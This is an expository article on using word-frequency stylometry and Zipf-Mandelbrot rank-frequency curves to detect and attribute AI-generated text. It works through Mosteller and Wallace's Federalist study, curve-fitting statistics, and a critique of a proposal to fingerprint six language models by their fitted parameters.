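# Word-frequency stylometry and the attribution of AI-generated text to a model or provider

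## What it means to attribute a text to a model

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. Scholars have long used it to work out who wrote unsigned or disputed texts, and in recent years researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the simplest case, an editor has a 500-word passage of unknown origin and wants to know which company's model wrote it. If "the" makes up six per cent of the passage and "of" three per cent, the editor can compare those figures with the same figures for a collection of texts from each company's models. Whether this comparison can settle anything depends first on exactly what the editor is asking.

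### Detection, attribution and verification

Detection means deciding whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Attribution means naming the specific source. Verification means testing whether outputs are consistent with the model that supposedly produced them. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) ranks attribution as harder than detection because it means choosing among many sources instead of answering yes or no. It ranks text that people and models wrote together as harder still.

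Detecting AI-generated text can matter even when attributing it to a provider does not. In a case from May 2026, it made no difference to anyone involved which company's model might have been used. Readers suspected that a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which the literary magazine Granta had published on its website, was partly AI-generated. Granta gave the story to Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked whether AI had been used. Claude's response was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Rausing (2026), Granta's publisher, reported this and acknowledged that nobody might ever know. The author was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

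A text can be attributed to a provider (the company that develops a model), a family of models, or an exact version. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on all three levels, asking them to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, one text at a time. The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 60% of the texts, the right family (Claude Opus, for example) for 41% and the exact model for 11%. Among texts by models released in 2026, it named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts. Fable 5.2 judged the texts by reading them, without a table of word counts, but other methods may also become less accurate as the attribution gets more specific.

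Classifiers trained on measured features show a similar drop. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, told eight model families apart with 81% accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5%. Telling the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from its 70-billion-parameter sibling, they reached 61%, where guessing would give 50%. (Usage of "family" varies. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, put every GPT model from GPT-3 to GPT-6 in one family, which makes their "family" nearly the same thing as a provider.)

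The amount of text matters as well as the level of the answer. The editor has one passage, but a customer who buys access to a model can collect hundreds of responses. *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a seller who bills for one model and secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one. A single response isn't enough to detect this. The method takes 200 responses, scores each by how surprising its tokens are under the claimed model, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the responses that still look unusual. When a tenth of the responses came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It essentially never did in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. Even a correct detection applies to the batch as a whole, so the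 customer may still be unable to tell which responses came from the cheaper model.

Attribution also depends on the list of candidates. In a closed set, the true source is certain to be on the list, while in an open set it may be missing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on outputs from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It picked the right model for 97.1% of new texts in this closed set, but it will also assign one of the five names to a passage from a sixth model. Modarres and colleagues observe that most earlier work uses closed sets, but the true source of the editor's 500 words may not be among the candidates.

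### Where a model's habits of wording come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical figure that models overuse, stresses that this process runs left to right and cannot take a token back.

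The expected number of times "the" appears in a generated text is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns to it at each step. A frequency habit therefore results from many separate probabilities, not from a set rate for the word. Each probability depends on both the model and the preceding words, including the user's request.

Training sets those probabilities. Sun and colleagues point out that the main models share an architecture, a next-token training objective and much of their training text. Even so, very small differences in training leave a mark on what a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three one-billion-parameter models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Using only the frequencies of word pieces, a simple classifier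 identified the right model 44.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The signal is weak, and training the classifier took a very large number of sample texts. Still, the models did not differ in anything a developer would ordinarily consider a design decision, and most of the detectable difference seems to come from the order of the data.

Later stages of training can change the frequency of individual words much more. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model, from before and after this stage, continue 9,853 half-finished medical abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. Because the two versions also differ in other parts of their training,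 Juzek and Ward ran a separate experiment in which people chose between paired abstracts of similar length and content. People chose the abstract with more of the words that the later version used more often 52.4% of the time. Training on enough such comparisons could plausibly amplify this slight preference into heavy use of those words.

A model's text also depends on settings at the time of use. A provider chooses the temperature, which controls how often the software draws less probable tokens, and may add a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's own. Some providers also apply a presence penalty, which lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared. This penalty should affect "the" and "of" almost immediately, since they are among the first words to appear in any passage. *API-TAIL* treats all these settings as legitimate choices that honest providers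 make, usually without documenting them.

### Why stylometry counts "the" and "of"

If word frequencies depend on the subject, it is sensible to count words that have little to do with it. These are function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. The classic demonstration is *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), which studied The Federalist, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison each had a claim to the same 12 of the 77 newspaper essays.

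Some obvious measures, such as average sentence length, were useless for telling Hamilton from Madison, whose sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. Content words were risky because their rates depend on the topic. Any writer will use "war" more in an essay on the armed forces than in one on voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "contextual". The best single discriminator they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

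To turn a count into evidence they needed a probability for each possible count. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events. If an author's expected number of uses is λ, the probability of seeing exactly x uses is

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{x}}{x!}$$

In a 2,000-word essay, λ for "upon" is 6 for Hamilton and one third for Madison. The probability that the word never appears is about 0.0025 under Hamilton and 0.72 under Madison, so its absence is roughly 290 times as probable if Madison wrote the essay. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. In a 500-word passage, the ratio is only about 4.

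One word is rarely enough to identify an author, so Mosteller and Wallace combined the ratios for 30 words. They trusted a second formula more, the negative binomial, which lets an author's rate of using a word vary between pieces of writing and so produces less extreme ratios. The odds favoured Madison for every disputed essay. They were lowest for No. 55, at about 80 to 1 after Mosteller and Wallace had reduced them to allow for known sources of exaggeration. To their surprise, the strongest evidence came from the dullest group of words: "to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also".

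Stylometrists have relied on such words ever since. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, give the usual reasons: function words occur in every text, depend only weakly on topic, and are hard for writers to control. The last reason concerns human attention; for a model, whether an instruction in the prompt can shift these words has to be tested. Mosteller and Wallace were also cautious about the effect of topic. They found pronouns and auxiliary verbs dangerously contextual and advised checking the other function words before relying on them.

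### Who needs an answer

Publishers and teachers mostly need detection, and for them a false accusation is the worst outcome. A teacher would need attribution only in a special case, such as when a school allows one assistant and bans the rest.

When someone has used a model to produce harmful or misleading material, Ko and colleagues argue, investigators often need to trace the model or provider as well as learn that the text is machine-generated. Even a fallible guess at the provider may be enough for an investigator, because it suggests whom to ask for records. Watermarks, which are statistical marks that a provider can add to a model's output, would make tracing easier, but only where the provider has chosen to use them.

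Customers who pay for a model over the internet need a way to verify which model they are getting, because they see only the text it returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this as an information asymmetry between buyer and provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found one that advertised OpenAI's GPT-5 at the official price while its responses had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

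A company that alleges copying wants to know a rival model's ancestry, meaning where its habits came from. It already knows which model wrote the text, since it can usually gather as much of the rival model's output as it likes. One form of copying is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission.

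### The attribution argument

Anyone who reasons from word counts to a named source is relying on something like this argument:

1. The model has stable frequency habits.
2. Those habits differ from the habits of the other candidates.
3. The text is long enough to show them.
4. The comparison texts match it in subject, genre and settings.
5. Nobody has altered the text since the model generated it.
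6. The true source is among the candidates, and no other source writes like it.

Therefore the candidate whose habits best match the text is its source.

Mosteller and Wallace could defend most of the equivalent premises for their own case. They had two candidates, 48 known pieces by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, and disputed essays of 1,100 to 3,000 words. They still considered it possible, though unlikely, that Hamilton had drafted the essays and Madison had heavily revised them. Their formal calculation gave odds of millions to one, but they said that even thousands to one may be too extreme once such possibilities are taken into account. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (Janicijevic, 2026) reports the conclusion of a 2009 survey that attribution among human authors is broadly solved when the candidates are fixed and sample text is ample. The same survey lists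 open candidate sets, changes of genre and very short texts as harder problems, and the editor with 500 words of unknown origin may well face all three.

The calculation does not show when a premise has failed. It always returns the closest candidate, even if the true source is not on the list.

"Frequency habits" can also mean two different measurements. A word-frequency profile records how often a source uses each of a fixed set of words. Burrows's Delta, a standard measure of the distance between texts, compares these profiles. A rank-frequency curve plots a text's word frequencies from highest to lowest, without recording which word has which frequency. The Zipf-Mandelbrot law is a formula for the curve's shape. Two models could have nearly identical curves but quite different profiles, so the premise that their habits differ might hold for profiles but fail for curves.

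## Rank-frequency curves and what they leave out

### Building a curve

This text has 24 words: "The cat sat by the door and the dog sat by the fire. The cat saw the dog, and the dog saw the cat." We can draw its rank-frequency curve by counting how often each word occurs, sorting the counts from highest to lowest, and numbering them. Words with equal counts can go in any order.

| Rank | Word | Count | Zipf's law (8 ÷ rank) |
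|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 8 | 8.0 |
| 2 | cat | 3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | dog | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | and | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | by | 2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | sat | 2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | saw | 2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | door | 1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | fire | 1 | 0.9 |

The curve is a plot of the counts against the ranks.

The last column follows a rule that the linguist George Kingsley Zipf made famous in the 1930s and 1940s: in a long text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The general form is

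$$f(r) = \frac{C}{r^{s}}$$

where C sets the scale and s is close to 1 for ordinary prose. Taking logarithms gives log f = log C − s log r, so on logarithmic axes the law is a straight line with slope −s.

Real texts usually bend away from that line at the top. In 1953 Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician later known for fractals, added a shift to the rank:

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^{s}}$$

Raising q flattens the top of the curve. With s = 1 and q = 0, the most common word is twice as frequent as the second. With q = 3, it is only 1.25 times as frequent. The same change has little effect further down, where the ratio between the words at ranks 100 and 200 falls only from 2 to 1.97. The exponent s controls how steeply the rest of the curve falls. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 increases that ratio from about 2 to about 2.8.

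The formula fits only part of most texts. In *Comparative Statistical Analysis of Word Frequencies in Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts*, Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii (2025) fitted it to Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*. With s = 1.01 and q = 2.26, it closely matched about the 110 most common words, but the frequencies of rarer words fell faster, with an exponent nearer 1.17. In *Beyond the Zipf-Mandelbrot law in quantitative linguistics*, Montemurro argues that such departures matter more as a corpus grows. According to *Approaches to the classification of complex systems* (2022), the exponent in very large collections rises from about 1 to 2 or more at high ranks that smaller samples rarely reach.

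### Mandelbrot's derivation

Mandelbrot also offered a reason for the formula. He assumed that each word takes some effort to send, and that a communicator wants to convey as much information as possible for a given average effort. The measure of information is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(r) ln p(r), which is highest when all words are equally common. But using all words equally would take a lot of effort, because most words in a large vocabulary need long codes.

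The cost of a word rises with the logarithm of its rank. With 26 letters there are 26 one-letter codes, 676 two-letter codes and 17,576 three-letter codes, so the length of the r-th shortest code grows roughly as log r. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, write the cost as log(r + q), where q allows for extra savings on the commonest words. The task is then to maximise H while the probabilities add up to 1 and the average cost stays fixed. Using Lagrange multipliers, μ for the first constraint and s for the second, and setting the derivative for each rank to zero gives

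$$-\ln p(r) - 1 - \mu - s\ln(r+q) = 0$$

which rearranges to

$$p(r) = \frac{e^{-1-\mu}}{(r+q)^{s}}$$

This is the Zipf-Mandelbrot law. The exponent s is the weight placed on effort, so a communicator with a tighter limit on effort has a higher s and relies more on words that take little effort. The power law depends on effort growing with the logarithm of rank. If effort rose in direct proportion to rank, the same calculation would give an exponential curve.

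Training a language model is closely related to minimising the length of a code for its training text, so Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin think it plausible that models learn this shape from human writing. If so, there is reason to expect different companies' models to have similar curves. The derivation does not determine which word gets which rank. A version of English with the frequencies of "of" and "the" swapped could satisfy it just as well.

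### Fitting a curve and judging the fit

The standard way to choose q and s is maximum likelihood. This method treats each word of the text as a random draw from the ranks, with the probabilities that the formula gives, and finds the values of q and s that make the observed counts most probable. For the cat-and-dog text, with nine ranks and q not allowed below zero, this gives s = 0.84 and q = 0.

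The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures how far the data stray from the fitted curve. It compares running totals: the share of the text that the top word accounts for, then the top two words, and so on. The statistic is the largest gap between the real total and the fitted one. In the example, the fitted curve gives the top word 31% of the text and its real share is 33%. No later gap is bigger, so the statistic is about 0.03. (On 24 words, even a much larger gap would be unremarkable.)

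The Akaike information criterion (AIC) helps decide whether an extra parameter is worth adding. It equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, and lower is better. Adding q to Zipf's law is therefore worthwhile only if it raises ln L by more than 1. In the example, q does not improve the fit, so Zipf's law has the lower AIC. AIC only compares the formulas it is given, so the better of two may still fit badly.

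Papers also often report R², the share of the variation in log-frequency that the fitted line or curve explains. A high R² is weak evidence that the counts follow that line or curve, because sorting guarantees that the counts never rise, and a falling line fits most falling sequences fairly well. For example, ten counts that halve at every step, from 512 down to 1, follow an exponential decline and not a power law, yet a straight line fitted to them on log-log axes has an R² of 0.91.

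The choice of axes also determines which words count most in the fit. On log-log axes, a word that occurs once weighs as much as "the", and because a text has far more rare words than common ones, rare words dominate. Fitting on ordinary axes favors common words instead. Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii, who used least squares on the raw frequencies, point out that this mainly reduces errors for the most common words. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, chose maximum likelihood because earlier work had found least-squares estimates of power laws unreliable. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin report high R² values for current models but put more weight on AIC and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.

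### The same curve from opposite habits

Sorting words by frequency discards which word has which count, and a better-fitting curve cannot recover that information. Suppose one text uses "the", "and" and "of" 5, 3 and 2 times, and another uses them 2, 3 and 5 times. Once sorted, both sets of counts are 5, 3, 2. The two texts therefore have the same curve, the same q and s, and the same measures of fit, even though they use "the" and "of" at different rates.

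A rank-frequency curve does not show which word has which count, however long the text is. If ten words all have different counts, there are 3,628,800 ways to match the words to the counts, and all of them produce the same curve.

A word-frequency profile keeps the difference. Treat the two sets of counts as the long-run rates of two sources, and suppose that a new passage contains "the" five times, "and" three times and "of" twice. If the words are independent draws, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first source is

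$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.2}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.3}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 15.6$$

With the curves alone, the ratio is exactly 1.

Something close to this swap happened in the essays that Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii studied. They compared 800 essays by school students on the effects of computers with 800 that a 13-billion-parameter open model wrote in answer to the same prompt. The students' three most common words were "the" (3.5%), "to" (3.5%) and "and" (2.9%). The model's were "and" (4.3%), "to" (3.4%) and "the" (2.5%). Comparing the curves matches the students' "the" with the model's "and", because both have rank 1. It shows a difference of 0.8 percentage points at that rank, but not that the two words have changed places.

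The same study gives some idea of how much word identity helps in practice, although it tested detection rather than attribution. A classifier that used only the share of words outside the thousand most common was right 83.5% of the time. Adding the rates of "the", "and", "you" and "are", along with the proportion of words that occur only once, raised accuracy to 98.5%. On a second collection, which paired student essays with essays by ChatGPT, the same additions raised accuracy from 51.3%, about chance, to 86.2%.

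Not all of that gain comes from knowing the words, because the proportion of once-only words, which had the largest weight in the second collection, is a feature of the curve. In the first collection, "you" had the largest weight. The prompt asked for a persuasive letter to a newspaper, and Mosteller and Wallace distrusted pronouns because their frequency varies with the kind of writing.

The fitted parameters were less useful. The human essays had the steeper curve in the first collection, with s = 1.24 against 1.04 for the model, but the flatter one in the second, with s = 1.09 against 1.40. Someone who had learned from the first collection that a low s means a machine would have mistaken the human essays in the second for the model's, and vice versa.

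### Zipf-like curves without a language

A source can produce a Zipf-like curve without a vocabulary or habits of wording. Mandelbrot and George A. Miller both showed this in the 1950s with random typing, often described as a monkey at a typewriter. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (Berman, 2025) works through a version of the argument.

Suppose that the monkey hits the space bar with probability 0.2 and otherwise hits one of 26 letters at random. A "word" is whatever appears between two spaces. Any particular word becomes 32.5 times less probable with each additional letter, since the next key must be a letter (probability 0.8) and the right one of 26. But each additional letter also multiplies the number of possible words by 26. Moving from words of one length to words one letter longer therefore multiplies the rank by about 26 and divides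 the frequency by 32.5. Repeated at every length, this is a power law, with an exponent of ln 32.5 ÷ ln 26, or about 1.07. For m letters and a space probability w, the exponent is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\ln(1-w)}{\ln m}$$

Berman concludes that a Zipf-like curve in a language model's output is an expected baseline and does not by itself indicate any understanding of language.

Miller had similarly doubted that Zipf's law revealed anything deep about language. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) recounts his introduction to a 1965 edition of one of Zipf's books, in which he offered a choice between "some universal property of the human mind" and "some necessary consequence of the laws of probability".

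*Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (Manin, 2007) raises a good objection to using the monkey to explain real language. The number of real words does not grow exponentially with their length, and English has nothing like 26 times as many six-letter words as five-letter ones. Real vocabularies therefore lack the mechanism that generates the monkey's curve, and Zipf's law in human language may have a more interesting cause. Attribution does not depend on settling this dispute, because a curve that both a novelist and a monkey can produce is weak evidence of who wrote a text.

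Cugini, Timpanaro and colleagues (2024), in *Universal emergence of local Zipf-Mandelbrot law*, prove something more general. Draw N independent numbers from any smooth probability distribution and sort them from largest to smallest. Then pick a rank r₀ and look only at the ranks around it. The Zipf-Mandelbrot formula has three adjustable constants, which is enough to match the height, slope and curvature of the sorted values at r₀. The remaining error grows with the cube of the distance from r₀, as a fraction of N. Random variation in the sample is much larger, of order 1/√N. The error therefore disappears into the noise as long as

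$$|r - r_0| \ll N^{5/6}$$

One of their examples is the bell curve, which is not a power law. They take 8 billion draws from it, roughly one for each person alive, and keep the 100 largest. Near rank 10, a Zipf-Mandelbrot curve fits the sorted values to within their random variation. Rankings of cities, earthquakes or chess players also usually show only the top of a long list, which may be why the law seems to appear everywhere.

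The theorem assumes independent draws, but each word a model generates depends on the words before it. The theorem is also local, so the best exponent may differ from one part of the ranking to another, and a single pair of q and s need not fit a whole curve. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin make both points about their own fits to model outputs, and add that the theorem does not predict where the parameters of different models will fall. They treat their range of ranks, up to about 10,000, as inside the theorem's window for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That seems generous, because N^(5/6) is then about 14,700 and the theorem applies only to distances much smaller than that.

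### Zipf's law as a test of human-like text

Before today's assistants existed, some researchers used Zipf's law to check whether a language model had learned the statistics of human writing. Meister and Cotterell showed in 2021 why this was a poor test. They trained several small neural models on English Wikipedia, the largest with 315 million parameters. They also built a trigram model, which predicts each word from how often it followed the previous two in the training text. They generated a million samples per model with each of three methods of choosing words, and compared the 10,000 most common words in each set with real Wikipedia text.

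The human text did not follow Zipf's law closely. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the best-fitting Zipf curve was 0.148, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neural models scored about the same, between 0.142 and 0.175. The trigram model with beam search, a method that favours the most probable sequences, produced the worst text but had the closest fit, at 0.119.

When Meister and Cotterell compared the models' curves directly with the human curve, the order changed completely. The trigram model with beam search was the furthest away, at 0.251, while no neural model was further than 0.046. These models are very outdated by the standards of 2026, but the reasoning does not depend on their quality, because if human text departs from the law, text that follows the law more closely can be less like human text.

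### Why the parameters change with length

A writer's q and s depend on how much of their writing is in the sample. Bernhardsson, Correa da Rocha and Minnhagen studied this in the novels and stories of Thomas Hardy, Herman Melville and D. H. Lawrence (*The meta book and size-dependent properties of written language*, 2009).

As a text gets longer, the count of its most common word grows in proportion, but the number of different words grows more slowly because the author has already used most of the words that come readily. The formula that Bernhardsson and colleagues fitted to Hardy's prose gives about 13,400 different words in 200,000 words of text and about 27,400 in a million, so five times as much text has only about twice the vocabulary.

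A longer sample of Hardy's writing has a steeper curve even if his style stays the same. Suppose that "the" is one word in twenty. In 200,000 words, the curve drops from 10,000 occurrences to 1 over 13,400 ranks. In a million words, it drops from 50,000 to 1 over 27,400 ranks. The average slope on logarithmic axes goes from about 0.97 to 1.06.

Bernhardsson and colleagues describe the same effect with a different exponent, γ, which measures how quickly the number of distinct words falls from those that occur once to those that occur twice, three times and so on. For a pure power law, s = 1/(γ − 1), so Zipf's law with s = 1 corresponds to γ = 2. They found that γ falls from 2 towards 1 as a text grows. For their full Hardy collection, γ was 1.73, which would make s about 1.4. This conversion is rough because their formula also includes an exponential cut-off for the most common words. Most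 other measures of vocabulary richness also change with text length, including several that their inventors proposed as constants.

The practical remedy is to compare texts of equal length. An editor with a 500-word passage should cut each provider's comparison texts into 500-word pieces before fitting anything. Even then, the estimate from a single passage will probably be noisy. Bernhardsson and colleagues found that matching by length works for human authors. The word-frequency distribution in a short story was close to the average for 200 equally long sections of the same author's collected work. Lawrence's books would have matched Melville's curve much less closely. They speculate that the way a person's curve changes with text length could serve as a fingerprint. They studied only three novelists, so this is only a suggestion, but it is the best argument here that the shape of the curve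 carries some information about its author.

### Why q and s move together

The fitted values of q and s partly compensate for each other, so they are not two separate facts about a text. Raising q flattens the upper part of the curve and raising s steepens it, so raising both can leave much of the curve nearly unchanged. With q = 2 and s = 1, the most common word is 34 times as frequent as the hundredth and 4 times as frequent as the tenth. With q = 2.6 and s = 1.05, the ratios are 33.7 and 3.7. An analyst could not distinguish these two curves using a short text.

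In extreme cases the parameters lose their meaning altogether. *Why Do Parameter Values in the Zipf-Mandelbrot Distribution Sometimes Explode?* examines fits to the frequencies of letters in Bulgarian and Slovene. As the fitting software ran for longer, both parameters kept growing while the fit barely improved. The reason is that the ratio between the frequencies at neighbouring ranks is

$$\frac{f(r+1)}{f(r)} = \left(\frac{r+q}{r+1+q}\right)^{s}$$

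If q and s both grow without limit while s/q stays constant, this ratio approaches e^(−s/q) at every rank, and the curve becomes a geometric decline that depends only on s/q. Letter frequencies are probably vulnerable to this because alphabets have only a few dozen letters, which makes the tail short. Word frequencies have a longer tail and usually give finite values of q and s, but other researchers have reported strong correlations between the two parameters there too.

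According to Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, Manin found that q and s are not fully independent under Mandelbrot's cost argument, so the pair carries less information as a fingerprint than two independent numbers would. The student essays are consistent with this. In both of Kudryavtseva and Kovalevskii's collections, the group with the higher s also had the higher q, with q at 7.6 against 4.2 in the first and 2.6 against 0.7 in the second. Treating the gaps in s and q as independent evidence would overstate the difference between the groups.

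### Another meaning of "rank"

In research on detecting AI-generated text, "rank" often means a token's place in a model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable at one position in the text. *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the text so far is the single word "President". The most probable next tokens are "Joe" (0.37), "Biden" (0.24) and "Donald" (0.11). "Joe" has rank 1 here, although it would be far down the frequency table of most texts. A few words later, its rank could be in the thousands.

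Detectors use these ranks because language models tend to choose tokens to which a model assigns high probability, and do so more consistently than people. Calculating the ranks requires a language model to score the text, whereas a rank-frequency curve requires only word counts.

The two are easy to confuse because Zipf's name appears in both. Companies that sell access to a model may reveal only the few most probable tokens at each position, so Bao and colleagues estimate the probabilities of the rest. One of their three methods assumes a Zipf-like decline. If the company reveals the top K tokens, the probability of the token at rank k, for k greater than K, is

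$$p(k) = p(K)\left(\frac{\beta}{k-K+\beta}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This has the same form as the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, with β as the shift and α as the exponent. But it describes the alternatives for a single token, most of which never appear in the text, and its parameters can change from one position to the next. Neither α nor β estimates the s or q you would get by counting the words in the finished passage.

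## Telling models apart by the shape of the curve

An auditor could recognise a model by its curve if the shape were distinctive enough, even though the curve does not show which word is which. In April 2026, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin proposed doing this with q and s alone. The auditor collects a body of text, counts its tokens, fits q and s, and compares them with the values for the model that supposedly wrote it. The auditor does not need to train a classifier or get the provider's cooperation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest using the method to catch resellers who quietly switch to a cheaper model and to estimate which model most likely wrote a text of unknown origin.

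### Six models and one formula

The study tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model received the same 100 prompts, 20 from each of five domains: news, biomedical abstracts, court cases, Python code and Reddit posts. Each prompt was one to three sentences long, and the model continued it freely at a temperature of 0.7. The output limit was 16,000 tokens for GPT-5.1, 8,000 for Gemini and 1,500 for the models that do not reason at length before answering. Total output ranged from about 77,000 tokens for Llama to 236,000 for GPT-5.1.

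Different companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin re-tokenized all the outputs with Llama 3.1's vocabulary. For each model they made six frequency tables, one for each of the five domains and one for all five together. They then fitted the Zipf-Mandelbrot formula to each of the 36 tables by maximum likelihood.

The formula fitted well, with R² above 0.94 in 34 of the 36 tables. The lowest value was 0.909, for Mistral Large on news. Zipf-Mandelbrot had a better Akaike score than plain Zipf in 35 tables. The exception was Claude's legal text, where the fitted q was close to zero, which makes the two formulas nearly identical. Most of the remaining error was in the ten most common tokens. In English prose these are largely punctuation marks and words like "the" and "of", so the formula is least accurate for the words stylometrists have relied on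 most.

A good fit for every model does not help with attribution, because text that follows the formula could then have come from any of them. The parameters have to differ. These are the values for all five domains together:

| Model | q | s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.13 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.89 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.74 | 0.95 |
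| Mistral Large | 1.63 | 1.00 |

### What "tens of standard deviations" means

GPT-5.1's q is 2.06 higher than Mistral Large's. To find out how much of such a difference could be chance, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin used the bootstrap, resampling the data many times and refitting each time to see how much q varied. The standard deviation of a model's q was typically between 0.03 and 0.10, so a difference of 2.06 is roughly 20 to 70 standard deviations. This is the basis for their claim of "tens of standard deviations of separation between model families" once a few thousand tokens are available.

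The calculation compares the two most extreme models, but attribution also requires telling each model from the one closest to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large differ by only 0.11 in q. Both estimates are uncertain, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single estimate, or 0.04 to 0.14. This puts the two models between 0.8 and 2.6 standard deviations apart in q. Gemini and Qwen are between 1.7 and 5.7 standard deviations apart.

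The exponent, s, helps separate Claude from Mistral. Mistral has the lower q and the higher s, and both make its curve steeper. According to the fitted values, Mistral's most common token is about 39 times as frequent as its hundredth most common, against 31 times for Claude. But Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin quote deviations only for q, so it's hard to say how dependable this extra separation is.

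The standard deviations also appear to come from the whole corpora, not from samples of a few thousand tokens. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so with 3,000 tokens the deviations would be five to nine times larger, between 0.15 and 0.9. At 0.9, even the full gap of 2.06 is little more than two standard deviations.

Even for the whole corpora, the bootstrap may understate the uncertainty. A frequency table does not record which response a token came from. If Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin resampled the tables, as their description implies, they treated about 100,000 tokens from 100 responses as independent draws. Tokens in the same response are not independent, because a response about an appeal will repeat "court" and "appeal" throughout. A different set of 100 prompts might therefore have changed q by more than the quoted deviations suggest. Resampling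 whole responses would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

### Subject matter changes the curve more than the model does

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin acknowledge the biggest difficulty: "The domain identity, not the model identity, is what moves the curve." The curve for GPT-5.1's news writing is closer to the curve for Qwen's news writing than to the one for GPT-5.1's code. Across the 36 tables, q runs from 0.04 to 5.81, nearly three times the range between models in the pooled text. Smaller samples explain little of this, because a table for one domain has about a fifth as many tokens as a pooled table, which should only about double the bootstrap deviations.

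Someone who compared Claude's legal text with the table above on q alone would wrongly attribute it to Mistral, because the text's q is close to zero and the nearest value in the table is Mistral Large's 1.63.

Differences between the models' pooled values could also partly reflect how much code each model wrote. Every model received 20 prompts per domain, but the models did not necessarily write the same amount in each. A model that answers coding prompts at length gives code more weight in its pooled table, which pulls its q towards the value for code.

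The auditor could sensibly compare legal text with legal text, but would then need reference values for each domain. The auditor would also need a new estimate of how far apart the models are within each domain, because the figure of "tens of standard deviations" applies to the mixture.

In *Analysis of the Discrete Distribution Patterns of AI-Generated Content* (2025), Zhu, Cai and colleagues found something similar with different models and methods. They gave models from eight American and Chinese providers 50 tasks in English and 50 in Chinese, covering chat, planning, evaluation, creative work and other writing. They counted words instead of tokens and fitted the formula by least squares. The English text came to about 91,000 characters per model, or perhaps 15,000 words.

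In English, the shift (q, which Zhu and colleagues call a) ranged from 1.58 to 3.05 across models, excluding one outlier at 0.28. It varied about as much across the five kinds of task, from 1.55 to 2.97. It was 2.80 for the half of the tasks restricted to golf and 2.62 for the rest. Language made more difference than any of these, since every Chinese fit had a negative shift, between −0.79 and −0.50.

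Zhu and colleagues also fitted the formula to the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in 15 genres. The values for the models' English text all fell within the range for the human genres. The ten samples with the largest shifts included human-written humour, detective stories and romances, along with the models' chat and creative writing. A large shift may therefore reflect the kind of writing more than who or what produced it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the parameters could help to assess the quality of a model's output, which does not require identifying the model.

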